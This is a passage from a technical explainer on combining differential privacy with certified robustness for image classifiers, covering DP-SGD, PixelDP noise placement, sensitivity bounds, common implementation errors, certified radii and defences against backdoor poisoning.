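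All of these experiments date from before 2025 and use small images. More recent work by Xu and Chen is mainly theoretical and analyses a two-layer network whose inputs have two patches, one with a feature of the class and one with random noise. The noise from DP-SGD leaves the network with random weights unrelated to the class, which an attacker can exploit. Their analysis gives an additional error proportional to √T · d · σ, where T is the number of training steps, d the size of the input and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Independent random steps usually accumulate in proportion to √T. The factor d is similar to the effect in the first section's sum of 10,000 pixels, where many tiny weights add up.

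Xu and Chen report that experiments on synthetic and real data agree with their theory. But the theory assumes that each batch contains at least a fixed share of the training set, and they present their result as applying to moderate dimensions. They cite other recent work in which privacy noise helps two-layer networks generalize in high dimensions. So their result is better evidence of how the harm can arise than of how large it is in a modern network.

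Training for robustness can weaken privacy for the training data. Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains the network on perturbed copies of its training images, which can increase each image's influence on the weights. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* describes how Song and colleagues tested six defences and found that all of them made membership inference more successful. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) proposes a stronger link, that adversarially non-robust features cause training data privacy.

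### Combining the two guarantees

Pinot and colleagues suggested that systems that need both privacy and robustness, such as image or voice classifiers, could get both with the same tools. In principle, a developer can do this simply by training a network with DP-SGD and then adding noise to every test image. The test noise does not weaken the privacy of the training records, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. The PixelDP guarantee holds for any fixed weights, including privately trained ones.

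A network trained only on clean images often misclassifies noisy ones, so it should train on noisy images too. But noisy copies of a private record can leak information about it. If each copy's gradient were clipped separately, a record with K copies could contribute up to K times as much to a training step as a record with one copy.

Wu and colleagues' method, DP-CERT, solves this by averaging the gradients of each record's original image and its K noisy copies before clipping the average to length C. Each record still contributes at most C, so ε and δ stay the same as in standard DP-SGD.

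The first number in each table cell is the accuracy on clean images without test noise. The second is the certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 0.25, with test noise of standard deviation 0.25. Both private methods have ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% / 83.6% | 89.3% / 55.5% | 94.8% / 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 98.1% / 88.3% | 85.9% / 53.2% | 89.7% / 3.3% |
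| DP-CERT with Gaussian copies | 98.1% / 95.7% | 84.8% / 75.8% | 87.6% / 41.8% |

On CIFAR-10, private training lowers ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points and training on noisy copies lowers it by another two, while certified accuracy rises from 3.3% to 41.8%. The comparison does not include a non-private network trained on noisy copies, so it does not show how much private training reduces certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and the privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images.

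Copies with Gaussian noise worked about as well as adversarial copies, which take much longer to compute, and using more copies made little difference. Within each model, the network's internal features tended to have a smaller Lipschitz constant around images with larger certified radii.

StoBatch, an earlier method from *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020), uses Laplace noise for both purposes. It adds noise to the training images and to the first hidden layer to protect the training records. It also trains on adversarial examples computed from the already noisy images, which is post-processing and requires no further access to the originals. At prediction time, it draws new noise of the same scale for each test image, and this noise provides the PixelDP guarantee.

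To find out how much robustness the privacy noise provides, Phan and colleagues compare its scale with the scale that PixelDP would need for perturbations of size 1 at a chosen ε. If the noise on the image is κ times as large, group privacy gives the same ε for perturbations up to size κ. The noise in the hidden layer gives another such size, φ. When a score depends on both noisy versions, their privacy losses add up. A perturbation of size r then costs ε · r/κ + ε · r/φ, which stays within ε as long as

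r ≤ κφ/(κ + φ)

For example, κ = 0.3 and φ = 0.6 give a combined size of 0.2. This is smaller than either value because two noisy views of an image reveal more about it than one view does.

The two goals support each other in this design. Halving the part of the training data's privacy budget that sets this noise doubles the noise, which doubles both κ and φ. This helps only while the network can still recognize images despite the noise.

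Wu and colleagues compared DP-CERT on CIFAR-10 with StoBatch and two related methods, SecureSGD and TransDenoiser. TransDenoiser was the strongest of these three, less than 40% ahead of second-place SecureSGD. DP-CERT reached up to 2.5 times TransDenoiser's certified accuracy under the same privacy guarantee. The comparison is not fully controlled, because they took the older methods' results from the TransDenoiser paper and tested DP-CERT on a different, smaller network.

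### Certifying training and prediction together

The methods above give two separate guarantees, one for changes to the training set and one for changes to the test image. A backdoor attack changes both. For example, an attacker could add images of stop signs to the training set, each with a small yellow mark and the label "yield sign", and later put the same mark on a real stop sign.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats training and prediction as a single randomized program that takes a training set and a test image as input. Two inputs are neighbours if their training sets differ in at most R records and their test images differ by at most a chosen distance in the 2-norm. If the most likely label stays the same for all neighbours of an input, a backdoor attack within those limits cannot succeed.

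The certificate has to combine the randomness from training with the randomness from the test noise. The paper describes each by its privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. This is the "dual" description of privacy in the title. The "primal" one is f-differential privacy, which describes how well an observer could tell neighbours apart. Privacy profiles are easier to combine numerically when the two mechanisms differ.

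The simplest case uses Deep Partition Aggregation, a method that splits the training set into N parts and trains one model on each. The combined program picks one of these models at random and applies it to a noisy copy of the test image. If the test noise alone has the profile δ_b(ε), the whole program has the profile

δ_c(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε)

The first term is the probability of picking a model whose training data the attacker has changed. The second covers the remaining cases, in which only the test noise provides protection.

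Suppose there are 100 models and two labels, and the program returns "stop sign" with probability 0.9. If the attacker changes R training records but leaves the test image alone, the probability of any answer changes by at most R/100, so "stop sign" keeps a majority for up to 39 changed records. Counting votes gives the same result, since 90 − 39 = 51.

Suppose the attacker can also move the test image by half the standard deviation of the noise. At ε = 0, the test noise has a δ of 0.197. With 25 changed records, the combined δ is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.197, or about 0.398, so "stop sign" keeps a probability of at least 0.502. With 26, the bound drops below one half. This calculation uses only the ε = 0 point of the profile, and choosing the best ε raises the certified number of changed records from 25 to 30.

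A robustness certificate of this kind does not make the training data private. For a single changed record, Deep Partition Aggregation with 100 parts has ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. These parameters are similar to those of the program in the first section that published each record in full with probability 1/1,000. A δ of 0.01 is small enough to protect a label that has probability 0.9, but far too large to protect a person's record.

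If DP-SGD replaces the partitions, the same analysis can provide both privacy and a joint certificate. The 2026 experiments used an 18-layer network fine-tuned on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a noise multiplier of 3, a clipping bound of 1 and batches of 128 images. The new analysis certified higher accuracy against changes to the training set alone than an earlier analysis based on Rényi divergence. It also corrected an error in the earlier work, which had used the sensitivity for one changed record even when r records changed. The correct bound is up to r times as large.

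The joint certificate takes a lot of computation because its probabilities are averages over the randomness of training, and estimating them requires training many models. Certifying against R added or removed records also requires checking R + 1 combinations of additions and removals. The guarantee weakens with longer training because every pass over the data uses more of the privacy budget, and the noise can reduce accuracy on images nobody has tampered with.

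## Building the predictor: bounding sensitivity and placing the noise

To build a PixelDP predictor, a designer can start from an ordinary scoring function Q and cut it into two parts, so that Q(x) = h(g(x)). The part g comes before the noise and the part h comes after it. The randomized scoring function is then

A(x) = h(g(x) + Z)

where Z is a vector of random numbers, one for each output of g.

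Only g needs mathematical analysis. If a change of size L in the image can move g's output only a limited distance, enough noise will hide the movement and make the noisy vector g(x) + Z differentially private. Since h uses only that vector, the scores are also differentially private, by the post-processing property. An earlier defence added randomness to every layer of a network, but Lecuyer and colleagues point out that the right amount at a single layer is enough.

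### Two kinds of noise

The right amount depends on the sensitivity of g:

Δ_{p,q} = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖_q / ‖x − x′‖_p, over all pairs x ≠ x′

Here the p-norm measures the attacker's change to the image, and the q-norm measures the resulting change in g's output. Laplace noise requires q = 1 and Gaussian noise requires q = 2. As before, L is the size of the largest perturbation the guarantee covers.

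**Laplace noise** has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is its scale. It gives (ε,0)-differential privacy if

b = Δ_{p,1} · L/ε

This follows from comparing the probability densities of the same noisy output for two neighbouring images, x and x′. In each coordinate, the densities differ by a factor of at most e^(d/b), where d is the distance between the two values of g in that coordinate. Multiplying these factors adds the distances, so the total factor is at most e^(‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁/b). The 1-norm is at most Δ_{p,1} · L, so the total factor is at most e^ε.

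The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, but Lecuyer and colleagues use σ for both. It means the standard deviation when they define the noise and the scale when they compute certificates. Anyone who puts the standard deviation into the certificate formula overstates the protected distance by 41%. The open-source library AIJack also calls the scale "sigma", though its code uses the value correctly.

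**Gaussian noise** has no such limit on the ratio of densities, which keeps growing as the output moves further from both values of g. Large ratios are rare, and δ allows for them. The classical formula from the section on neighbours is σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ_{p,2} · L/ε, where the square root is about 2.54 for δ = 0.05. It is guaranteed only for ε up to 1. Balle and Wang (2018) proved in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that noise proportional to 1/ε eventually becomes too small as ε grows. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, for example, the formula gives σ = 0.254 · Δ_{p,2} · L, but by their exact condition the smallest valid δ at that σ is about 0.21. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) lists many papers that used the classical formula where it fails.

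Laplace noise is a poor match for 2-norm attacks. A vector with d entries can have a 1-norm up to √d times its 2-norm, so a bound on Δ_{2,2} gives only a very loose one on Δ_{2,1}. In the networks of Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, the noise layer has 12,288 entries and √d is about 111. They avoid this factor by allowing a δ. Laplace noise of scale b then satisfies the definition with

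ε = S²/(2b²) + (S/b) · √(2 ln(1/δ)), where S = Δ_{2,2} · L

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this requires a standard deviation of 3.73 · S, compared with 2.54 · S for Gaussian noise. So Gaussian noise is still the better choice for 2-norm attacks.

### The sensitivity of a linear layer

If g is a single linear layer, g(x) = Wx, its sensitivity is a norm of the matrix W. Take an "image" of two pixels and the matrix

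W = [3 0; 4 5]

with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its columns are (3, 4) and (0, 5).

| Attack | Noise | Sensitivity | How to compute it | Value for W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Laplace | Δ_{1,1} | largest 1-norm of a column | 7 |
| 1-norm | Gaussian | Δ_{1,2} | largest 2-norm of a column | 5 |
| 2-norm | Gaussian | Δ_{2,2} | largest singular value | 6.71 |

The columns matter for 1-norm attacks because raising the first pixel by 1 changes the output by exactly the first column. If an attacker splits the same budget between both pixels, the output changes by a weighted mixture of the columns, which is never longer than the longest column.

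For 2-norm attacks, the sensitivity is the largest singular value of W, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. WᵀW = [25 20; 20 25] has eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the sensitivity is √45, or 6.71. The worst perturbation changes both pixels equally. For example, the change (1, 1) has a 2-norm of 1.41 and moves the output by (3, 9), which has a 2-norm of 9.49.

This layer needs Laplace noise of scale 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 to cover perturbations of 1-norm 0.1 at ε = 1. It needs Gaussian noise with σ = 2.54 × 6.71 × 0.1, or about 1.7, to cover perturbations of 2-norm 0.1 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

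*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends training the network to have lower sensitivity, because it then needs less noise and loses less accuracy. This helps only if training reduces the sensitivity by a larger factor than it reduces the differences that h needs for classification. Dividing W by 7, for example, reduces the Laplace noise to a seventh, but it also reduces the differences between a stop sign and a yield sign to a seventh, so accuracy does not improve.

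Attacks in the ∞-norm are harder to handle. The worst case moves every pixel by the full amount, either up or down. With two pixels it is easy to try every combination, and (1, 1) again gives the largest 2-norm, 9.49. But n pixels have 2ⁿ combinations, so Lecuyer and colleagues use upper bounds instead. One is √n · Δ_{2,2}, which is exact for this W. Another is √m times the largest 1-norm of a row, where m is the number of outputs, which gives 12.7. They found such bounds too loose for a practical defence.

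Convolutions are also linear, but their norms are easy to get wrong. A convolution slides a small filter across the image, so each pixel is multiplied by several of the filter's coefficients. For Δ_{1,1}, Lecuyer and colleagues add up the absolute values of all the coefficients for one input channel, which is accurate if the filter moves one pixel at a time. Yan and colleagues applied the same rule to vision transformers, which cut the image into separate squares and use a linear layer, the patch embedding, to turn each square into a vector. With squares of 4 × 4 pixels, each pixel is multiplied by the coefficients at only one of the filter's 16 positions, but the rule counts all 16.

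The overestimate left the guarantee valid but made the signal far too weak. On CIFAR-10, with noise for L = 0.03, accuracy was 28.9%, compared with 92.9% without noise. When Yan and colleagues kept the same Laplace noise but limited Δ_{2,2} instead, accuracy was 85.5%. They trained each network only once, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

For 2-norm attacks, the usual mistake is instead to underestimate a convolution's sensitivity. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) writes a one-dimensional convolution of width 2k + 1 as a matrix applied to overlapping pieces of the input. Each input value appears in up to 2k + 1 pieces, so the layer's sensitivity can be up to √(2k + 1) times the norm of that matrix. For a 3 × 3 filter on an image, the factor can similarly be as high as 3. To keep the sensitivity at or below 1, a designer who limits the matrix norm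 to 1 must also divide the layer's output by this factor.

### Four places for the noise

If the noise is added directly to the pixels, g is the identity function and its sensitivity is 1. The rest of the network can have any structure, but it has to classify noisy images.

**After the first layer.** Most of Lecuyer and colleagues' networks add the noise after the first convolution, whose sensitivity follows from the matrix norms above. For Gaussian noise and 2-norm attacks, this has no advantage in principle over adding noise to the image. If Δ_{2,2} is at most 1, anyone who has the noisy pixels x + Z can multiply them by W and add more noise where necessary to get a vector with the same distribution as Wx + Z. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) reports results consistent with this argument. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25,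 accuracy was 80.8% with noise in the image and 80.2% with noise after the first layer.

When g has several layers, the product of their sensitivities is an upper bound on the sensitivity of the whole. This bound can be extremely loose because it uses the worst direction for each layer separately, even when no single perturbation is the worst for all of them. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a sensitivity of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true sensitivity is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, while the true sensitivity is still 1.

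Some layers have no finite bound on their sensitivity. Self-attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so over an unlimited range of inputs it gets steeper without limit, as x² does. Yan and colleagues therefore add the noise before the first attention layer. Attention does have bounds over a limited range of inputs, but they depend on details of the network and don't directly limit the effect of a change in the pixels.

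Zeng and colleagues made it possible to add the noise deeper in the network by building g from orthogonal layers, which preserve 2-norm distances, and activation functions that do not increase them. The sensitivity of g is then at most 1, however many layers it has. They wanted to speed up certification, which uses many noise draws per image, and with this design g is computed only once per image while h is repeated for each draw. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network.

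| Layers before the noise | Time per image | Accuracy, σ = 0.25 | Accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 s | 80.8% | 93.2% |
| 9 | 7.9 s | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| 13 | 6.1 s | 71.3% | 79.4% |

Accuracy falls even without noise, so the constrained layers seem to cause the drop. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such layers are harder to train and less expressive.

**In a separate auto-encoder.** An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small one with noise after its first convolution and placed it in front of Inception-v3, a large network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The classifier is then part of h, so it needs no analysis, and the designer only has to train the small network from scratch. Lecuyer and colleagues also trained Inception for another 20,000 steps on the auto-encoder's output, which changed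 its weights but not its structure.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged. It adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, removes as much of it as possible with a denoiser, and passes the result to the classifier. The denoiser is part of h, so it can affect accuracy but cannot invalidate the guarantee. The method also works with commercial image-recognition services whose weights are secret.

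Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needed further training. They ran the diffusion model for one step instead of the usual hundreds, which was faster and gave higher accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that errors accumulate over many steps, and the result can differ considerably from the original image.

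### Training with noise

The guarantee concerns only prediction, so a designer could in theory train the network without noise. Lecuyer and colleagues report that this gives almost no certified accuracy. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues report certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 0.5 of 4% for a classifier trained on clean images and 52% for one trained on noisy images.

Training with noise after a trainable layer creates a new problem, because the optimizer can reduce the loss most easily by making g's output larger. If the weights of g grow by a factor of 100 and the noise stays the same, the noise hardly affects the scores. The sensitivity also grows by a factor of 100, so an intended ε of 1 becomes 100, and a factor of e^100 is too large to guarantee anything. Adding the noise to the image avoids this problem because g then has no weights.

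A training step for the other placements therefore has an extra part:

1. Compute g for a batch of images and add one draw of noise to each output.
2. Compute the loss from the resulting scores and update all the weights as usual.
3. Bring the sensitivity of g back to 1 or less.

This costs little. In Lecuyer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a training step took at most 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary network.

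For Δ_{1,1}, the third part is simple: divide each column by its 1-norm. The columns (3, 4) and (0, 5) become (3/7, 4/7) and (0, 1). For Δ_{2,2}, limiting the length of each row or column is not enough. A matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 has a largest singular value of 10. Lecuyer and colleagues instead use a projection step from Cisse and colleagues, which replaces W with

(1 + β) · W − β · W Wᵀ W

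where β is a small positive number. This changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³, which moves it towards 1.

With β = 0.01, however, one step lowers a singular value of 1.2 only to 1.195. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the sensitivity as 1 after the projection, but Cisse and colleagues describe the method as approximate, and they sometimes apply it to only some of the rows to save time. If the true sensitivity is 1.195, noise intended for L = 0.1 covers perturbations only up to 0.084 at the same ε and δ. Using the largest singular value of the finished weights as Δ corrects this. Yan and colleagues reset the sensitivity to 1 after every training step and check it again when they load the network.

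### Errors that break the guarantee

A network with an invalid guarantee can run normally and score well on test images, often suspiciously well, because too little noise reaches h.

The most direct error is a **skip connection around the noise**. Skip connections, which are common in modern networks, carry a layer's output past one or more later layers. They are harmless within h, and within g they count towards its sensitivity. But a connection from before the noise to after it gives h a noise-free copy of the data, so post-processing no longer applies. The typical symptom is that accuracy barely falls when the designer trains with more noise. The designer can test for the error directly by replacing g(x) + Z with a fixed vector and trying different images. The scores must be the same for every image.

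If accuracy stays the same when noise is added, this can also mean that g has no bound. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues added noise after the first attention layer of a transformer. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, accuracy stayed at the noise-free level however much noise they added, so this network provided no certificate.

**Input-dependent standardization** subtracts each image's average brightness and divides by the standard deviation of its pixels. For a nearly uniform grey image with a standard deviation of 0.01, this makes a small perturbation up to 100 times larger. The resulting error may not show on ordinary photographs, so tests should include images with very low contrast. Lecuyer and colleagues removed this step from their networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and the ordinary networks became more accurate.

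Rescaling every image by the same fixed factor is safe if the designer accounts for it. Carlini and colleagues use a diffusion model that expects pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. This doubles all distances, so they halve the certified radius to express it on the 0 to 1 scale.

**Batch normalization before the noise** usually multiplies each channel by a constant at prediction time, based on averages from the training data. If a channel's standard deviation in training was 0.1, the layer can multiply a perturbation by 10. Checking only the convolution's weights would miss this, so the designer has to compute the norm of both layers together. If the layer uses averages from the current batch instead, its output for one image also depends on the other images in the batch. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) notes that Parseval networks do not strictly enforce their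 intended bound, because the method ignores batch normalization.

Finally, a designer may **measure sensitivity on data** instead of proving a bound. Measurement finds the largest change among the perturbations tried, but a worse one may exist. With the matrix W above, the perturbation (1, −1) moves the output by (3, −1), a ratio of only 2.24 in the 2-norm. Noise based on that figure would be a third of what the true sensitivity of 6.71 requires. With thousands of pixels, random trials usually miss the worst direction by far more. A default value can also understate the sensitivity. AIJack's code sets it to 1 by default, which is correct for noise in the pixels but not necessarily for noise after another layer. An attack can reveal this mistake, but accuracy on test images cannot, since less noise only raises accuracy. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, some earlier randomized defences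 were vulnerable because they had not matched their noise to the sensitivity of the layers before it.

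## Turning the privacy inequality into a robustness certificate

PixelDP limits how much the probability of any set of outputs can change. The final classifier, called the smoothed classifier, averages each label's score over the noise and returns the label with the highest expected score. It is deterministic because the average over all possible noise is a fixed number for each image. Certifying its label therefore requires a limit on how much an expected score can change.

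### A bound on expected scores

Let A_k(x) be the random score of label k for the image x. If A satisfies (ε,δ)-PixelDP and its scores lie between 0 and 1, then for every neighbour x + α

E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x + α)] + δ

The proof starts by writing the average as an area:

E[A_k(x)] = ∫₀¹ Pr[A_k(x) > t] dt

For example, suppose a score is 0.4 on half of all calls and 1 on the other half, so its average is 0.7. The probability that it exceeds t is 1 for t below 0.4 and 1/2 for t between 0.4 and 1. The area is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/2, which is also 0.7. The formula works in general because a score of s exceeds exactly the thresholds from 0 to s, an interval of length s.

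For any threshold t, the score vectors whose k-th entry exceeds t form a set of outputs. The privacy inequality holds for every set of outputs, so it holds for this one:

Pr[A_k(x) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A_k(x + α) > t] + δ

Integrating both sides over t from 0 to 1 turns the two probabilities into expected scores. The δ term is unchanged because the interval has length 1. For scores between 0 and b, it would become b·δ.

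Lecuyer and colleagues describe this bound as rather obvious but not previously stated. However, the case δ = 0 had appeared in Roth's 2014 lecture notes, *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, where the averaged quantity is a person's benefit from the outcome. Roth proves that a program is ε-differentially private if and only if the expected value of every non-negative function of its output changes by at most a factor of e^ε between neighbours. The "if" part follows from applying this condition to the function that equals 1 on a set S and 0 elsewhere, since its expected value is the probability of S, which gives the original definition.

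### The robustness condition

Let k be the label with the highest expected score at x, and let i be any other label. To change the prediction, an attacker has to bring the score of some label i up to the score of k. The bound limits both scores at the perturbed image:

- The score of k is at least (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε.
- The score of i is at most e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

The first limit is the bound rearranged, and the second is the bound with the two images swapped. If the first number is larger than the second for every i, the label cannot change. Multiplying both by e^ε and moving δ to the other side gives the robustness condition:

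E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max_{i≠k} E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

We only need to check the runner-up, since every other label has a smaller upper limit. The factor e^(2ε) is the product of one e^ε for the possible fall in the top score and another for the possible rise in the runner-up's. The δ also appears twice, once for each score, and the runner-up's δ is multiplied by e^ε.

A certificate with δ = 0.05 holds with certainty if the expected scores are known exactly, because δ is not the probability that the certificate is wrong. In the worst case, a perturbation makes the program return a score of 0 for "stop sign" on an extra 5% of calls. A score can fall by at most 1 on any call, so the expected score falls by at most 0.05, and the condition already allows for this. In practice, an operator estimates the expected scores from a limited number of noisy runs, which adds a small probability of failure.

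A positive δ makes certificates harder to obtain. Even when ε is close to 0, the top score must lead by more than 2δ. With δ = 0.05, a lead of 0.1 or less is never enough.

### Working out a radius

Take the stop-sign image with expected scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose the network adds Laplace noise of scale b to every pixel. A perturbation of 1-norm r then has ε = r/b and δ = 0. The condition is

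0.9 > e^(2ε) · 0.1

so e^(2ε) must be below 9, and ε must be below ln 3, or about 1.10. The certified radius is therefore about 1.10b. At that distance the two limits meet, because 0.9/3 and 0.1 × 3 are both 0.3. With b = 0.1 the radius is just under 0.11, which covers a change of 0.1 to one pixel or of 0.01 to each of ten pixels.

For Laplace noise in the pixels, the general formula is

certified radius = (b/2) · ln(top score / runner-up score)

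If the noise comes after a layer with sensitivity Δ, the radius is smaller by a factor of Δ.

| Expected scores | Ratio of top two | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99 | 2.30b |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 | 1.10b |
| 0.5, and 0.1 for each of five other labels | 5 | 0.80b |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.10b |

The ratio of the top score to the second-highest score matters more than whether the top label has a majority. A label that scores 0.5 against five other labels at 0.1 each has about eight times the radius of a label that scores 0.55 against one other label at 0.45.

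The last image in the table fails the check at ε = 0.2, which corresponds to a perturbation of 0.2b. The runner-up's side of the condition is 0.45 × e^0.4, or 0.67, which is more than 0.55. The privacy guarantee would allow a neighbour with scores of 0.451 and 0.549, whose label is "yield sign". The image may have no such neighbour under this particular network. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a loose certificate can fail even when the model is robust.

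The radius of 1.10b is conservative because it allows for both scores being 0.3. With two labels this is impossible, since the scores add up to 1. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) reports that the original privacy-based bounds are sound but loose, and that later analyses obtain a larger radius from the same noise.

With Gaussian noise, the operator looks for the largest perturbation that meets the condition, keeping ε at or below 1 as the classical formula requires. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition holds for ε up to 0.98. If the noise is added to the pixels, this gives a 2-norm radius of 0.39σ.

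The certified radius depends on the image's scores, so it can be larger or smaller than the L that the designer used to set the noise. Laplace noise of scale 0.1 gives ε = 1 at L = 0.1. With that noise, the image with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 has a radius of 0.23, and the one with 0.55 and 0.45 has a radius of 0.01.

The choice of score also affects the radius. Suppose a network gives "stop sign" a score of 0.6 on 90% of noisy runs and 0.4 on the other 10%. Its expected scores are 0.58 and 0.42, which give a radius of 0.16b. If each run instead counts as one vote for its top label, the expected scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the radius is 1.10b. The proof allows this because votes are scores between 0 and 1. Lecuyer and colleagues found that votes gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the network was slightly less accurate under actual attacks.

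### Predicting a number instead of a label

Some networks predict a number that can be negative, such as a steering angle. Lecuyer and colleagues originally stated their bound for such outputs too, and later corrected it. The mistake did not affect their results for classification, where scores are never negative.

The bound on expected output can fail when outputs may be negative. Suppose a program returns +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each on one image, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 on its neighbour. No probability changes by more than a factor of 1.25, so the pair satisfies the privacy inequality with ε = ln 1.25 and δ = 0. But the expected output is 0 on the first image and 0.2 on the second, so no multiple of the first can bound the second. Roth's notes already contained a warning about this. The original proof mistakenly added the integral over negative outputs instead of subtracting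 it.

The correction splits the output into a positive part A₊ = max(0, A) and a negative part A₋ = −min(0, A). Neither part is ever negative, so the bound applies to each, and A = A₊ − A₋. If the output lies between a and b, with a ≤ 0 ≤ b, the expected output at any neighbour is

- at most e^ε · E[A₊(x)] − e^(−ε) · E[A₋(x)] + (b − e^(−ε)·a) · δ
- at least e^(−ε) · E[A₊(x)] − e^ε · E[A₋(x)] − (e^(−ε)·b − a) · δ

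The upper limit is the largest possible positive part minus the smallest possible negative part. In the example above, this is 1.25 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.225, which correctly allows for 0.2.

Suppose a steering network's output lies between −30 and 30 degrees, with an average positive part of 12 and an average negative part of 2, so the expected angle is 10 degrees. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the expected angle for any neighbouring image lies between 8.6 and 11.5 degrees. With δ = 0.01, the range widens to between 8.1 and 12.0 degrees.

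The limits are multiplicative, so they depend on where zero is. If the designer added 30 to every angle so that no output was negative, the same calculation with δ = 0 would give a range from 6.2 to 14.2 degrees after subtracting the 30.

The δ term grows with the range of outputs, so a network with unbounded output needs noise with δ = 0, such as Laplace noise. Alternatively, Lecuyer and colleagues propose cutting off the output at some large value and using a comparatively small δ.

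Regression has no label to preserve, so a robustness certificate requires choosing how much the output may change. For networks averaged over Gaussian noise, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) looks for the largest 2-norm radius around the input in which the averaged output stays within a chosen tolerance of its original value.

### What a certificate covers

PixelDP is a property of the whole function, but a certificate also uses the expected scores at one input, so it applies only to the prediction at that input. The same network can certify one photograph to 1.10b and another to 0.10b, and it cannot certify an image on which two labels tie for the top score.

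An operator sees only the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have perturbed. The certificate is still useful if the operator knows how much an attacker can change an image. Suppose that limit is b and the received image has a certified radius of 1.10b. The original image then lies within the certified radius of the received one, so the attack has not changed the predicted label.

This argument fails if the attacker can make a larger change. Changing a picture of a stop sign by 5b might produce an image that scores 0.9 for "yield sign", and that image would have its own certified radius of 1.10b. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Position* that adversarial examples can have certificates too, so a certificate alone does not show whether somebody has tampered with an image.

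A certified label can also be wrong without any attack. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label an expected score of 0.75. That label is certified for every image, including images that belong to other classes.

Real smoothed classifiers also make many mistakes. In an ImageNet experiment in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the prediction procedure returned the true label on 65% of images and a wrong label on 23%. It abstained on the other 12% because 100 noisy runs were not enough to determine the top label. The procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's, so the smoothed classifier itself was wrong in nearly all of the 23%.

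Cullen and colleagues warn that words like "guarantee" may lead users to expect more protection than they get and to neglect other security measures. They also argue that certificates can help an attacker, who can avoid searching for adversarial examples within the certified radius. They recommend giving only trusted people access to certificates.

### Two ways to use certificates

Lecuyer and colleagues propose two uses for the certificate. In the first, a system acts on a prediction only if its certified radius meets a threshold, and passes the other images to a person. On CIFAR-10 with a 2-norm threshold of 0.05, their network certified more than 60% of the images, and 93.9% of the certified predictions were correct. Raising the threshold made the certified predictions fewer but more accurate.

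Filtering in this way guarantees that any two images passing the filter with different labels are more than 2T apart. If two images have certified radii of at least T and are no more than 2T apart, the image halfway between them is within both radii, so all three have the same label. Cullen and colleagues describe a similar "global" form of robustness, in which two nearby inputs get the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them.

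An attacker could still make the system abstain. If the threshold is b and the original image has a radius of 1.10b, a perturbation of 0.2b could lower the radius to 0.90b. The label would stay the same, but the system would no longer act on it. Where delays are harmful, the operator needs images whose radius exceeds the threshold by at least the size of the expected attack.

The second use is for systems that must act on every image. The developer computes certified accuracy on a test set, which gives a lower limit on accuracy under any attack up to size T. For example, 100 test images might divide as follows:

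| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius of at least T | 66 | 4 |
| Smaller certified radius | 20 | 10 |

The ordinary accuracy is 86% and the certified accuracy is 66%. No attack of size T or less can reduce the number of correct answers below 66, but such an attack might change the 20 correct predictions with smaller radii. For the first use, the relevant figure is the accuracy among certified predictions, which is 66 out of 70, or 94%.

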